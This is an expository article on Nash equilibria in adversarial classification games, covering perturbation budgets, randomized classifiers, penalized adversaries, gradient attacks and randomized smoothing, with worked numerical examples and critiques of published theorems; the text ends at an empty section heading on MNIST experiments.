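# Nash equilibria in adversarial classification games and the role of randomized classifiers

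## The game between a classifier and an adversary with a perturbation budget

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph or "spam" to a message. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier labels it wrongly. Neural networks are easy to fool in this way. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) stated that most defenses had so far either failed against newer attacks or required too much computation.

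Game theory can be used to study the best possible defense against an adversary. The defender picks a classifier, and the adversary alters inputs within a fixed limit. Every error is a loss to the defender and an equal gain to the adversary. A Nash equilibrium is a classifier and an attack such that neither player would change their choice on learning the other's. Published theorems seem to disagree about whether an equilibrium exists and whether the defender can do better by picking a classifier at random. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, trace part of the disagreement to how large a set of classifiers each theorem allows.

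### Adversarial risk

The data are labeled inputs $(x,y)$ drawn from a probability distribution $P$. Inputs belong to a space with a distance $d$, and labels belong to a finite set. A deterministic classifier $h$ assigns each input $x$ one label $h(x)$. Its 0-1 loss $\ell((x,y),h)$ is 1 if $h(x)\neq y$ and 0 if $h(x)=y$, so its average loss over $P$, the ordinary risk, is its error rate.

The adversary sees $(x,y)$ and may replace $x$ with any $x'$ at distance at most $\varepsilon$. This $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. It applies to each input separately, so the adversary cannot save movement on one input and spend it on another. For the CIFAR image collections, small color photographs on which researchers often test defenses, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, give 0.031 as a typical budget when distance means the largest change to any one pixel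 value, and 0.4 to 0.8 when it means Euclidean distance. The adversarial risk is the expected loss when every input goes to the worst point within reach:

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell\big((x',y),h\big)\Big].$$

(The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound, and the infimum, "inf", the greatest lower bound. Reading them as maximum and minimum does little harm until the question arises whether any strategy reaches them.)

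The correct label stays $y$ however the adversary perturbs $x$, so even a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean data can have positive adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, note that this risk can be zero only if the classes lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. They also point out that the formula for adversarial risk is undefined for some pathological classifiers, because the worst-case loss is not measurable in the usual sense, and they fix this by using a slightly larger family of measurable sets.

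In an example from Meunier and colleagues, half of the data have label −1 and are at the point 0 on a line. The other half have label +1 and are split equally between −1 and +1. The adversary's budget is 1. Classifier $h_1$ predicts +1 to the left of −1/2 and −1 elsewhere. Classifier $h_2$ is its mirror image and predicts +1 only to the right of 1/2. With no adversary, $h_1$ errs only on the data at +1, so its risk is 1/4. The adversary can move the data at 0 to −1, where $h_1$ predicts +1, and the data at −1 to 0, where $h_1$ predicts −1. Since $h_1$ already misclassifies the data at +1, its adversarial risk is 1. By symmetry, so is that of $h_2$.

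### An attack as a map and as a distribution

The most direct way to describe an attack, used by Pinot and colleagues for the adversary's strategies, is as a map for each label, $x\mapsto T_y(x)$, that moves no point farther than $\varepsilon$. Applying these maps to all the data produces a new distribution, the push-forward of $P$, and the error rate of $h$ under the attack is its ordinary error rate on that distribution. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) includes a lemma that the adversarial risk of $h$ on $P$ equals its ordinary risk on the push-forward of $P$ by the map that is worst for $h$.

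The other description defines the adversary by the distributions $Q$ it can reach. A distribution $Q$ is reachable if the probability mass of $P$ can be paired with that of $Q$ so that paired points have the same label and lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. This description is more permissive than one based on maps because it also covers an adversary who chooses at random where to move each input. In the three-point example, the adversary may send half of the mass at 0 to −1 and the other half to +1, which no map can do because a map gives each labeled point a single destination.

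An adversary gains nothing by randomizing against a fixed classifier, because the average loss over several perturbed points cannot exceed the loss at the worst of them. Proving this formally takes some care with measurability. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved that an adversary who moves points at random causes the same risk as one who picks a reachable distribution. Meunier and colleagues then proved that both risks match the formula above for bounded losses that satisfy a mild continuity condition, and Pydi and Jog (2022) proved the same for the 0-1 loss with two classes and practically any decision boundary. Randomizing helps the adversary only when it has to commit before the defender does.

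### Moving first and moving second

In a two-player zero-sum game one number settles the outcome. One player tries to make it small and the other tries to make it large. Here the number is $r(h,Q)$, the error rate of classifier $h$ on the attacked distribution $Q$. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the opponent. A pure strategy is a single classifier, or a single rule that sends each labeled input to one perturbed input. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game such a pair $(h^*,Q^*)$ is a saddle point:

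$$r(h^*,Q)\;\le\; r(h^*,Q^*)\;\le\; r(h,Q^*)\qquad\text{for all } h \text{ and } Q.$$

Suppose the defender commits first and the adversary replies. The best the defender can secure is $\inf_h\sup_Q r(h,Q)$, which is the lowest achievable adversarial risk. If the adversary commits first, the outcome is $\sup_Q\inf_h r(h,Q)$. Moving second never hurts:

$$\sup_Q\inf_h r(h,Q)\;\le\;\inf_h\sup_Q r(h,Q).$$

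This inequality is weak duality, and *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (Calder, 2025) proves it in two lines. For any fixed attack $Q_0$ and every $h$, $r(h,Q_0)\le\sup_Q r(h,Q)$, and taking the infimum over $h$ gives $\inf_h r(h,Q_0)\le\inf_h\sup_Q r(h,Q)$. The right-hand side does not depend on $Q_0$, so the bound still holds after taking the supremum over $Q_0$ on the left. The argument uses no properties of classifiers, distances or losses. The difference between the two sides of weak duality is the duality gap. When it is zero, the common number is the value of the game.

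A saddle point exists exactly when the duality gap is zero, some $h^*$ achieves the outer infimum on the right and some $Q^*$ achieves the outer supremum on the left. In one direction, a saddle point gives

$$\inf_h\sup_Q r\;\le\;\sup_Q r(h^*,Q)=r(h^*,Q^*)=\inf_h r(h,Q^*)\;\le\;\sup_Q\inf_h r,$$

which is weak duality reversed, so all of these numbers coincide. In the other, take an optimal $h^*$ and an optimal $Q^*$ and call the common value $v$. Then $v=\inf_h r(h,Q^*)\le r(h^*,Q^*)\le\sup_Q r(h^*,Q)=v$. Both inequalities must be equalities, and that is the saddle-point condition.

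An equilibrium requires that both players can achieve their optima. When there are infinitely many classifiers to choose from, the lowest adversarial risk may be a limit that classifiers approach but never reach. The game can then have a value but only approximate equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than $\delta$ by changing strategy, for any chosen $\delta > 0$.

### Matching pennies

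The standard example of a game without a pure equilibrium is matching pennies. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. Let the adversary win 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ:

| | Adversary: heads | Adversary: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender: heads** | 1 | 0 |
| **Defender: tails** | 0 | 1 |

In every cell, the losing player would do better by switching strategies, so no cell is a saddle point. The outcome is 1 if the defender commits first and 0 if the adversary does, so the duality gap is 1.

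If the defender plays heads with probability $p$, the adversary earns $p$ on average by playing heads and $1-p$ by playing tails, and chooses whichever is larger. The defender minimizes this payoff by choosing $p=1/2$, which limits the adversary to 1/2. By the same calculation, the adversary can guarantee an average of 1/2 by flipping a fair coin. Both players flipping fair coins is therefore a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has a value when both players can randomize. Most sets of classifiers are infinite, so his theorem does not cover games over them.

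Both players have to randomize to remove the advantage of moving second. Calder gives an example with payoff $xy$, in which the maximizer picks $x$ from $\{-1, 1\}$ and the minimizer picks $y$ from the interval $[-1, 1]$. This is matching pennies, with stakes of plus and minus 1, in which only the minimizer may randomize. The payoff is −1 if the maximizer commits first and 0 if the minimizer does, so each player still does better by moving second.

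Matching pennies also sits inside the three-point example. Suppose the defender has only $h_1$ and $h_2$. Moving the data at 0 to the left fools $h_1$ alone, and moving them to the right fools $h_2$ alone. The data at −1 and +1, once moved to 0, fool both. The error rate is then 1/2 plus half the payoff of a game of matching pennies, which gives these outcomes:

| Who may randomize | Defender commits first | Adversary commits first |
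|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 1 | 1/2 |
| Defender only | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Adversary only | 1 | 3/4 |
| Both players | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The two orders agree only in the last row. Within each column, only the first mover's freedom to randomize makes a difference, because whoever moves second always has a pure best response. This is true of finite games in general, and lecture notes for the University of Pennsylvania's *NETS 412*, a course on algorithmic game theory, use it to simplify their definitions.

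### What the adversary knows

A randomized classifier gives each input a probability distribution over labels and draws the label from it. Its 0-1 loss at $(x,y)$ is the probability of a wrong label. A mixture is a randomized classifier of a particular kind: it draws one classifier from a base set of deterministic classifiers, with fixed probabilities $\mu$, and uses that classifier's label. Its adversarial risk is

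$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\,\ell\big((x',y),h\big)\Big].$$

The supremum is taken outside the inner expectation because the adversary picks $x'$ knowing the probabilities $\mu$ but not which classifier will be drawn. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give the adversary the full classifier, its gradients and unlimited queries, and withhold only the outcome of the draw.

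Mixing helps only if the adversary cannot see which classifier was drawn. An adversary who sees the draw can tailor the attack to that classifier, so the mixture's risk becomes the average of its members' adversarial risks, which is never below the lowest of them. In the three-point example, an even mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ has adversarial risk 3/4 when the draw is hidden and 1 when the adversary sees it.

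*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction in security games, treating an attacker who observes which network links the defender is monitoring separately from one who observes only the monitoring probabilities. Outside zero-sum games, though, hiding the drawn classifier can hurt the learner. In strategic classification, applicants adjust their features to win a favorable decision, such as a loan, while their true qualifications stay the same. According to *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), a learner who hides the draw in this setting may suffer regret (losses beyond those of the best fixed classifier) that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while revealing the draw allows slower growth. The argument for hiding the draw does not apply here because the applicants want to be accepted, which is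 different from wanting the learner to be wrong.

Even in the zero-sum game, the risk formula measures average performance against one attempt per input. If the adversary can retry and needs only one success, a randomized classifier that is right half the time at the attacked point has a 1/1024 chance of classifying all ten of ten independent attempts correctly. The draws must also be unpredictable, which not every decision-maker can manage unaided. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports that language models playing matching pennies without a randomization tool play nearly pure strategies, and that an opponent needs relatively few observations to exploit the remaining predictability.

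### What the answers depend on

Randomization no longer helps in the three-point example if the defender may use any classifier. The constant classifier that always answers +1 errs only on the data with label −1, and no movement changes its answers, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. The adversary can move all the data to 0, where the two labels are then equally common, so every classifier, randomized or not, errs at least half the time. These two strategies form a pure Nash equilibrium with value 1/2. The even mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which looked useful when the defender had only those two classifiers, does worse than the constant classifier. Whether randomization helps therefore depends on which deterministic classifiers it is compared with.

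Whether attacking carries a penalty matters too. In the same equilibrium, the adversary gains nothing against the constant classifier by moving the data with label +1 to 0. It does so only because moving carries no penalty, and even a small one, like the one Pinot and colleagues impose, would stop it. The number of classes also matters, because ruling out one label settles the answer only when there are two. The last condition is the choice of loss. The 0-1 loss counts the errors people care about but provides no useful gradient, so in practice training minimizes a smoother surrogate loss, whose minimum need not give the lowest adversarial risk.

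## Why two deterministic players may have no equilibrium

In the three-point example, a small penalty for moving points removes the pure equilibrium. A theorem by Pinot and colleagues states more generally that, with two classes and a penalty on the attack, no deterministic classifier and deterministic attack are best responses to each other. An adversary penalized for every move attacks only near the decision boundary. This leaves a strip of inputs that the defender would rather label differently, and once the defender does so, the old attack is no longer the best one. The argument works for most classifiers, but the theorem as stated has an exception, and Pinot and colleagues drew stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

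### The penalized game

The labels are +1 and −1, and the inputs lie in some region of Euclidean space. Both labels must have full support, meaning each has a positive probability of occurring in every neighborhood of every input. This is a strong idealization for photographs, because it gives every picture some chance of carrying the wrong label.

The defender may use any classifier that is the sign of a continuous function $g$. The classifier outputs +1 where $g(x)>0$, −1 where $g(x)<0$, and 0 on the boundary, where $g(x)=0$. An output of 0 counts as an error for either label, so the adversary only has to move an input to the boundary. Two-class neural networks with continuous activation functions are classifiers of this kind.

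The adversary chooses a map $T_y$ for each label, still subject to the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ (here below 1), but now also pays for using it:

$$r_\lambda(h,T)=\Pr\big[h(T_y(x))\neq y\big]-\lambda\,\Omega(T),\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

Pinot and colleagues consider two penalties $\Omega$. The mass penalty is the share of inputs that the attack moves, and the norm penalty is the average distance it moves them. The game remains zero-sum, so the penalty lowers the adversary's payoff and raises the defender's by the same amount.

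### The proof

Take a classifier $h$ and an input $x$ with label +1. If $h$ already misclassifies $x$, the adversary gets the maximum payoff of 1 by leaving it in place. If $h$ predicts +1 everywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, moving $x$ incurs a penalty and gains nothing. The remaining inputs are classified correctly but lie close enough to the boundary for the adversary to change the prediction. Moving one of them earns 1, minus a penalty of $\lambda$ under the mass penalty or at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ under the norm penalty, so the adversary attacks all of them. Under the mass penalty, all reachable points where $h$ predicts −1 are equally good destinations. Under the norm penalty, the best destination is the nearest point of the boundary. The same reasoning applies to inputs with label −1, with the signs reversed.

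Under the mass penalty, then, an ordinary error is worth 1 to the adversary and a successful attack is worth $1-\lambda$. Writing $R_0(h)$ for the ordinary risk, the worst case for $h$ is

$$\sup_T r_\lambda(h,T)=R_0(h)+(1-\lambda)\big(R_\varepsilon(h)-R_0(h)\big)=\lambda R_0(h)+(1-\lambda)R_\varepsilon(h).$$

A defender who moves first is therefore minimizing a weighted average of ordinary risk and adversarial risk.

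Against a fixed attack, the penalty is the same for every classifier, so the defender minimizes the error rate on the attacked data. If $h$ is a best response, then in any part of the region where $h$ outputs +1, label +1 must be at least as common as label −1 after the attack. Otherwise the defender could lower the error rate by relabeling that part.

The strip just inside the +1 region violates this condition. The attack has moved every +1 input out of the strip but left the −1 inputs there in place, because $h$ already misclassified them. Full support guarantees that there are some such −1 inputs, so the defender gains by relabeling the strip −1. The new classifier must also be the sign of a continuous function, but because the gain is strict, the defender can relabel a slightly smaller area with a suitable edge and still gain. So $h$ is never a best response to an attack that is a best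 response to $h$.

The argument requires full support. Suppose instead that all the +1 inputs lie between 1 and 2, all the −1 inputs lie between −2 and −1, and the budget is 0.5. The adversary then can't move any input across a boundary at 0, so it does nothing, and the players are in a pure equilibrium with risk 0. The argument also requires the defender to have a classifier that relabels at least part of the strip. A linear classifier can do this by shifting its boundary, unless the boundary has to pass through the origin.

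### Two normal distributions

Let the inputs labeled +1 and −1 follow normal distributions with means 1 and −1, respectively, and variance 1. The labels are equally likely and the budget is 0.5. The classifier with its boundary at 0 has ordinary risk $\Phi(-1)\approx 0.159$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

Suppose first that the adversary incurs no penalty for attacking. It can shift every +1 input left by 0.5 and every −1 input right by 0.5. The attacked data then follow two normal distributions with means 0.5 and −0.5, for which a boundary at 0 is still optimal, with risk $\Phi(-0.5)\approx 0.309$. The shift is also a best response to this classifier, because it causes every error the adversary can cause, so the two strategies form a pure Nash equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues illustrate this case with a pair of Gaussian curves and call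 the equilibrium trivial. Pydi and Jog (2019) derive optimal adversarial classifiers for normal, uniform and triangular distributions on the line.

Adding a mass penalty gives the adversary a reason to move less data. The full shift moves all the data but changes the classifier's output only for +1 inputs between 0 and 0.5 and −1 inputs between −0.5 and 0, which make up 15% of the data. Shifting only these inputs keeps the risk at 0.309 and lowers the penalty from $\lambda$ to $0.150\lambda$.

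After this lower-penalty attack, all inputs between 0 and 0.5 have label −1, and all inputs between −0.5 and 0 have label +1. The defender can classify both strips correctly by using the sign of $x(x^2-\tfrac14)$. The only remaining errors are +1 inputs below −0.5 and −1 inputs above 0.5, so the risk against this attack drops to $\Phi(-1.5)\approx 0.067$. The next table gives the error rates, without deducting any penalty.

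| Classifier | No attack | Shift everything | Shift only the strips | Worst attack on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Strips relabeled | 0.217 | 0.350 | 0.067 | 0.500 |

The relabeled classifier works well against one attack but poorly in general. It has three boundaries instead of one, and an adversary who responds to it can raise its error rate to one half. The defender would then want to change the classifier again.

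With the norm penalty, the adversary moves the same inputs but stops at 0, so 15% of the data end up there, half of them with each label. The defender would like to answer −1 just to the right of 0, +1 just to the left, and one of the two labels at 0. A classifier that is the sign of a continuous function cannot do this, because if it answers +1 at 0, it also answers +1 slightly to the right. The defender can bring the risk as close to 0.142 as desired but cannot reach it, so it has no best response to this attack.

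### An exception

The proof requires a strip that the adversary can empty, and a constant classifier has none. Suppose the inputs follow the same standard normal distribution under both labels, and 60% of the data have label +1. The classifier that always outputs +1 has risk 0.4. No attack can change its output, so the adversary's best response is to do nothing. On the unattacked data, label +1 is more likely at every input, so the constant classifier is the defender's best response. This is a pure Nash equilibrium, although every premise of the theorem holds: both labels have full support, the constant function 1 is continuous, and $\lambda$ can be any number between 0 and 1.

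The same thing can happen without a constant classifier. Suppose the inputs form two clusters more than $\varepsilon$ apart, with one label more likely at every point of the first cluster and the other label more likely at every point of the second. The defender can then give each cluster its more likely label, and no attack helps the adversary. The theorem therefore needs the extra condition that the adversary can exploit the boundary of any classifier with the lowest ordinary risk. The two normal distributions with means 1 and −1 satisfy this condition.

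This exception barely weakens the theorem, since Pinot and colleagues were surely not considering problems in which the adversary never wants to attack. But it makes the word "always" too strong in the consequences they state.

### Is the penalty realistic?

Pinot and colleagues argue that an adversary who faces no penalty is unrealistic. Against a self-driving car, such an adversary would alter every image the camera might receive, including images the classifier already gets wrong and images on which no attack can succeed. Real attackers have limited computing power and want to avoid detection. The mass penalty is meant to represent a limit on the number of queries the adversary sends to the classifier. The norm penalty resembles the objective of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a well-known method that searches for small perturbations.

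These points are reasonable, but it is less clear that the equilibrium without a penalty is trivial. In that equilibrium the adversary makes some moves that gain nothing, but such indifference is common in game theory. In matching pennies, a player whose opponent chooses heads and tails with equal probability is also indifferent between them, yet the equilibrium still requires that player to choose each with equal probability. However, a small penalty for playing heads would only change the probabilities in matching pennies, whereas a small penalty for moving inputs removes the pure equilibrium of the classification game.

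The unpenalized equilibrium does not depend on the symmetry of the two bell curves either. In their 2022 paper, Pydi and Jog proved that the game without a penalty has a pure equilibrium for any two class distributions on Euclidean space, in any proportion, if the defender may use practically any decision region. They attribute the difference between this result and the nonexistence theorem to the penalty, which they describe as replacing the limit on how far each point may move. Pinot and colleagues actually keep that limit and add the penalty to it, but the penalty still explains the difference because it breaks the adversary's indifference.

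Any equilibrium of the unpenalized game remains an approximate equilibrium after the penalty is added, with a duality gap of at most $\lambda$. The defender still cannot gain by deviating, because the penalty does not depend on the classifier. The adversary already could not cause more errors, so it can gain only by reducing its penalty, which saves at most $\lambda$. In the example with two normal distributions, the adversary can save $0.85\lambda$ by no longer moving the other 85% of the data. If $\lambda=0.01$, this is less than one percentage point of error.

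At the other extreme, if $\lambda$ is 1 or more under the mass penalty, no attack gains more than its penalty. Doing nothing is then a best response to every classifier, so it forms a pure equilibrium with any classifier that has the lowest ordinary risk. Exact equilibria therefore exist when attacks carry no penalty and when the penalty is this large, but usually not in between.

So a penalty is realistic, but when it is small, the nonexistence of an equilibrium is mostly an artifact of requiring exact best responses. The theorem has more practical content when the penalty is large, but that case is further from what people usually measure. In their own experiments, Pinot and colleagues report accuracy under attack with no penalty deducted. Meunier and colleagues, a group that includes Pinot, later wrote that the earlier findings depended on how one defines the adversary, and pointed out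 that the earlier work had not considered adversaries who randomize.

### Does a strict duality gap follow?

One consequence Pinot and colleagues draw from their theorem is that the duality gap is always strictly positive, so the adversary always does better by moving second. They interpret this as a limit on transferable attacks, which succeed against a wide range of classifiers. An attack chosen without knowing the classifier could never be as good as one tailored to it.

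The absence of a saddle point guarantees a positive gap only when both players have optimal strategies. The proof in the appendix shows that no two strategies are best responses to each other, but not that either player has an optimal strategy. In the exception with 60% of one label, the gap is zero because the outcome is 0.4 whoever moves first.

A direct calculation confirms the claim in the example with two normal distributions. Let $\lambda=1/2$ with the mass penalty. A boundary at 0 minimizes both the ordinary risk and the adversarial risk, so the lowest value a defender who moves first can guarantee is $(0.159+0.309)/2\approx 0.234$.

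Now let the adversary move first, and suppose that the defender considers only two replies, a boundary at −0.25 and a boundary at 0.25. Count the adversary's average earnings against the two:

- A +1 input above 0.25 fools neither classifier. Moving it by up to 0.5 can fool the one with its boundary at 0.25 but never both, so a move gains at most 1/2 on average and costs 1/2.
- A +1 input between the two boundaries already fools one classifier. Moving it so that it fools both gains another 1/2 and costs 1/2.
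- A +1 input below −0.25 fools both classifiers without moving.

The same holds for −1 inputs by symmetry. So for any attack, the adversary's average payoff over the two replies is at most $\tfrac12(\Phi(-0.75)+\Phi(-1.25))\approx 0.166$, which is what it gets by leaving the data alone. At least one of the two replies must give the adversary no more than this average, so an adversary who moves first gets at most 0.166. An adversary who moves second gets 0.234, which is more than 0.06 higher.

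A similar argument repairs the claim for many other cases. Meunier and colleagues note that, in the game without a penalty, the value when the adversary moves first is the same whether or not the classifier may randomize. This also holds in the penalized game, because the penalty does not depend on the classifier. That value therefore cannot exceed the worst-case payoff of any mixture. Pinot and colleagues have a separate theorem that, for any given deterministic classifier, some mixture does better. If the theorem applies to a deterministic classifier that is optimal for a defender moving first, the gap must be strict. It remains to show that such a classifier exists, but the argument requires nothing about the adversary's optimum. For small penalties the gap is strict but tiny, so a transferable attack may do almost as well as a tailored one.

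### Is every deterministic defense vulnerable?

The other consequence is that no deterministic defense can withstand every attack. This claim has several possible meanings, and the theorem has different implications for each.

The theorem does not rule out a deterministic classifier with the lowest worst-case risk. In the example with two normal distributions, the boundary at 0 minimizes the penalized worst-case risk for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, although it belongs to no equilibrium of the penalized game. A defender who wants the best guarantee among deterministic classifiers can still use this boundary, because the guarantee already allows for an adversary who moves second.

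Pinot and colleagues also write that no deterministic classifier can claim to be more robust than all others against any possible attack. This is true in the example, but it has little to do with equilibria. When attacking is free, the boundary at 0 is part of an equilibrium, but even then it is not the best reply to every attack. Against the attack that shifts only the strips, it has risk 0.309, while the relabeled classifier has 0.067. Randomizing does not help either, because a randomized classifier that matched 0.067 against that attack would have to agree with the relabeled classifier almost everywhere, and would then share its adversarial risk of 0.5.

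Apart from the exception, then, a defender and an adversary who take turns playing best responses will never settle on a fixed pair of strategies. Pinot and colleagues apply this to adversarial training, a standard defense that trains the classifier on perturbed inputs. They argue that once the classifier has adapted to one attack, a different attack will be optimal against it, so adversarial training can never give a perfect defense. This is a fair objection to training against an attack and then using the same attack as the final test, but it is weaker against a procedure that recomputes the attack as the classifier changes and aims to minimize the worst-case risk, because a minimum of that risk need not be part of an equilibrium.

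Even when an equilibrium exists, players who take turns best-responding to each other may fail to find it. In the unpenalized example, the adversary can respond to the boundary at 0 by shifting only the strips, which is as good a response as shifting everything. The defender then relabels the strips, and both players have left the equilibrium. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating best responses may fail to converge even for linear classifiers, in a game with a unique pure equilibrium.

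## Equilibria for linear and locally linear classifiers

Balcan and colleagues found players who never settle on a strategy, but the game they studied has a pure equilibrium simple enough to write down. So does an earlier game, which Pal and Vidal (2020) solved in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. Both games restrict the defender, who can only shift the inputs of a fixed classifier in Pal and Vidal's game and can only choose a linear classifier in Balcan and colleagues' game. Neither game penalizes the adversary for moving points.

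### Two perturbations of one input

In Pal and Vidal's game, the classifier outputs $\operatorname{sgn} f(x)$ for a fixed function $f$. Pal and Vidal assume that this is the correct label of $x$, so the classifier makes no errors on clean data. The adversary adds a vector $a(x)$, which may depend on the input, and the defender adds a vector $v$, which is the same for every input. Both vectors have Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$, and the players choose them at the same time. The adversary scores 1 if the classifier's output at $x+a(x)+v$ differs from the correct label and −1 otherwise, so its average score is twice the error rate, minus 1.

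Adding $v$ to every input replaces $f(x)$ with $f(x+v)$, which shifts the decision boundary by $-v$ without changing its shape. The defender's pure strategies are therefore translated copies of one classifier, and choosing $v$ at random gives a mixture of them. Pal and Vidal justify using the same $v$ for every input by noting that the defender receives only the perturbed input, without the original or its label. This is a reason for $v$ not to depend on the original input $x$, but $v$ could still depend on the perturbed input $x+a(x)$.

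The remaining assumption is that $f$ is locally linear, meaning that it coincides with its linear approximation at each data point everywhere within $2\varepsilon$ of that point. The radius is $2\varepsilon$ because that is the farthest the two perturbations together can move the point. The two players therefore compete over a single flat piece of boundary at each input.

### The robust set and the gradient attack

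Let $m(x)=|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ be the distance from $x$ to this flat boundary, and let $n(x)$ be the unit vector that points from the boundary toward $x$. After both perturbations, the input's distance from the boundary, counted as negative on the wrong side, is

$$m(x)+n(x)\cdot v+n(x)\cdot a(x).$$

The adversary can lower the last term to $-\varepsilon$ and no further, and it does so by moving straight at the boundary, $a(x)=-\varepsilon\,n(x)$. This is the fast gradient method (FGM), a single step of full length along the gradient of $f$ in the harmful direction. An input therefore survives every attack exactly when $v$ belongs to its robust set

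$$R(x)=\{v:\ \|v\|\le\varepsilon,\ \ m(x)+n(x)\cdot v\ge\varepsilon\},$$

where a point that ends exactly on the boundary counts as correct. Geometrically, $R(x)$ is a ball with a slice cut off by a plane. For an input at least $2\varepsilon$ from the boundary it is the whole ball, and for an input at least $\varepsilon$ away it contains $v=0$, so that input needs no defense. Closer inputs need a push away from the boundary. The push $v=\varepsilon\,n(x)$ always protects $x$, but the defender has only one $v$ for all inputs, and they may need pushes in different directions.

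The FGM step minimizes the distance given above for every $v$. No other attack does better against any fixed $v$, so none does better against a random $v$ either. The FGM step is therefore a weakly dominant strategy. Unlike a player of matching pennies, the adversary does not need to guess the opponent's move.

The defender then only has to find the best reply to FGM. Let $\varphi(v)$ be the share of the data whose robust set contains $v$. Against FGM, the defense $v$ leaves a share $\varphi(v)$ of the data correctly classified, so the adversary's average score is $(1-\varphi(v))-\varphi(v)=1-2\varphi(v)$. A random $v$ gives the defender an average of values of $\varphi$, which cannot exceed the largest one. That largest value exists because every robust set is closed and $v$ ranges over a closed ball. If $v^*$ attains it, FGM and $v^*$ form a Nash equilibrium with payoff

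$$1-2\varphi(v^*),$$

and the equilibrium robust accuracy (one minus the adversarial risk) is $\varphi(v^*)$.

Pal and Vidal call this a "winner takes all" result at the extremes, since the defender saves everything if $\varphi(v^*)=1$ and nothing if $\varphi(v^*)=0$. In their model, every input off the boundary has a robust set of positive volume, so $\varphi$ is positive for some $v$ and the adversary can't win completely. If the whole boundary is a single line or plane, the defender can always save at least half the data by pushing every input toward the side of the more common label.

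### An example on the line

Suppose $f(x)=x$ and $\varepsilon=1$, with 60% of the data at 0.5 and 40% at −0.5. FGM moves the points at 0.5 to −0.5 and the points at −0.5 to 0.5, so without a defense every prediction is wrong. Adding $v=0.75$ to every attacked point moves the 60% from −0.5 to 0.25, so they are classified correctly again. The other 40% move from 0.5 to 1.25 and are still misclassified.

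| Defense | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| $v=0.75$ | 60% | 60% |
| $v=-0.75$ | 40% | 40% |
| $v=0.75$ or $-0.75$, each half the time | 50% | 50% |
| $v$ uniform between −1 and 1 | 75% | 25% |

The equilibrium payoff is $1-2(0.6)=-0.2$. Shifting the classifier lowers its accuracy on clean data from 100% to 60%, because it then predicts +1 for every point. No classifier of any kind would do better under attack, because the adversary can move all the data to 0.

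### Smoothing that need not be random

Pal and Vidal state their theorem for a defense they call randomized smoothing, which draws $v$ uniformly from the set of maximizers of $\varphi$. In the example, that set is the interval from 0.5 to 1, and every draw from it saves the same 60%. They later remark that a defense which always plays one maximizer is just as good, and their experiments use a single vector. The theorem therefore describes a pure equilibrium, and randomizing over the maximizers neither helps nor hurts the defender.

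Later papers have missed this. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) describes the equilibrium defense as a uniform draw from all allowed perturbations. In the example, that draw saves 25% of the data, less than half of what the best fixed vector saves. Balcan and colleagues summarize the theorem as an equilibrium between a gradient attack and randomized smoothing, but the paper they cite for the smoothing is about a different method.

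That paper is *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). Their smoothed classifier returns the label that a base classifier is most likely to give when normally distributed noise is added to the input. The noise has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, regardless of the base classifier's shape. Because the final answer is a majority vote, it is deterministic apart from the sampling needed to estimate the vote. With two classes, the method guarantees for each input that no perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes the answer, where $p$ is the winning label's probability under the noise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy against perturbations of Euclidean length below 0.5.

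Cohen and colleagues proved that Gaussian smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged. With $\sigma=1$, a point at 0.5 keeps its sign with probability $\Phi(0.5)\approx 0.69$, and the guaranteed radius is $\Phi^{-1}(0.69)\approx 0.5$, its actual distance from the boundary. Smoothing therefore leaves accuracy under attack at 0% in the example. Using the label from one noisy draw instead of the majority vote helps somewhat, but accuracy stays below 50% because symmetric noise returns an attacked point to its original side less than half the time. Pal and Vidal sensibly conclude that the shift should depend on the classifier.

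Wu and colleagues found the single $v$ too strict and let the defender's perturbation depend on the received input. Their defense moves the input to a nearby point where the network's predicted probabilities are far from uniform. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of the best network they tested from 66.2% to 72.7% against AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. Random noise raised it only to 67.8%. However, these attacks targeted the undefended network. When Wu and colleagues attacked the defense itself on another network, the defended accuracy fell from 66.4% to 65.8%, still above the 63.2% with no defense. Because the shift depends on the input, the defended network is not a translated copy of the original, so Pal and Vidal's equilibrium no longer applies.

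### Experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

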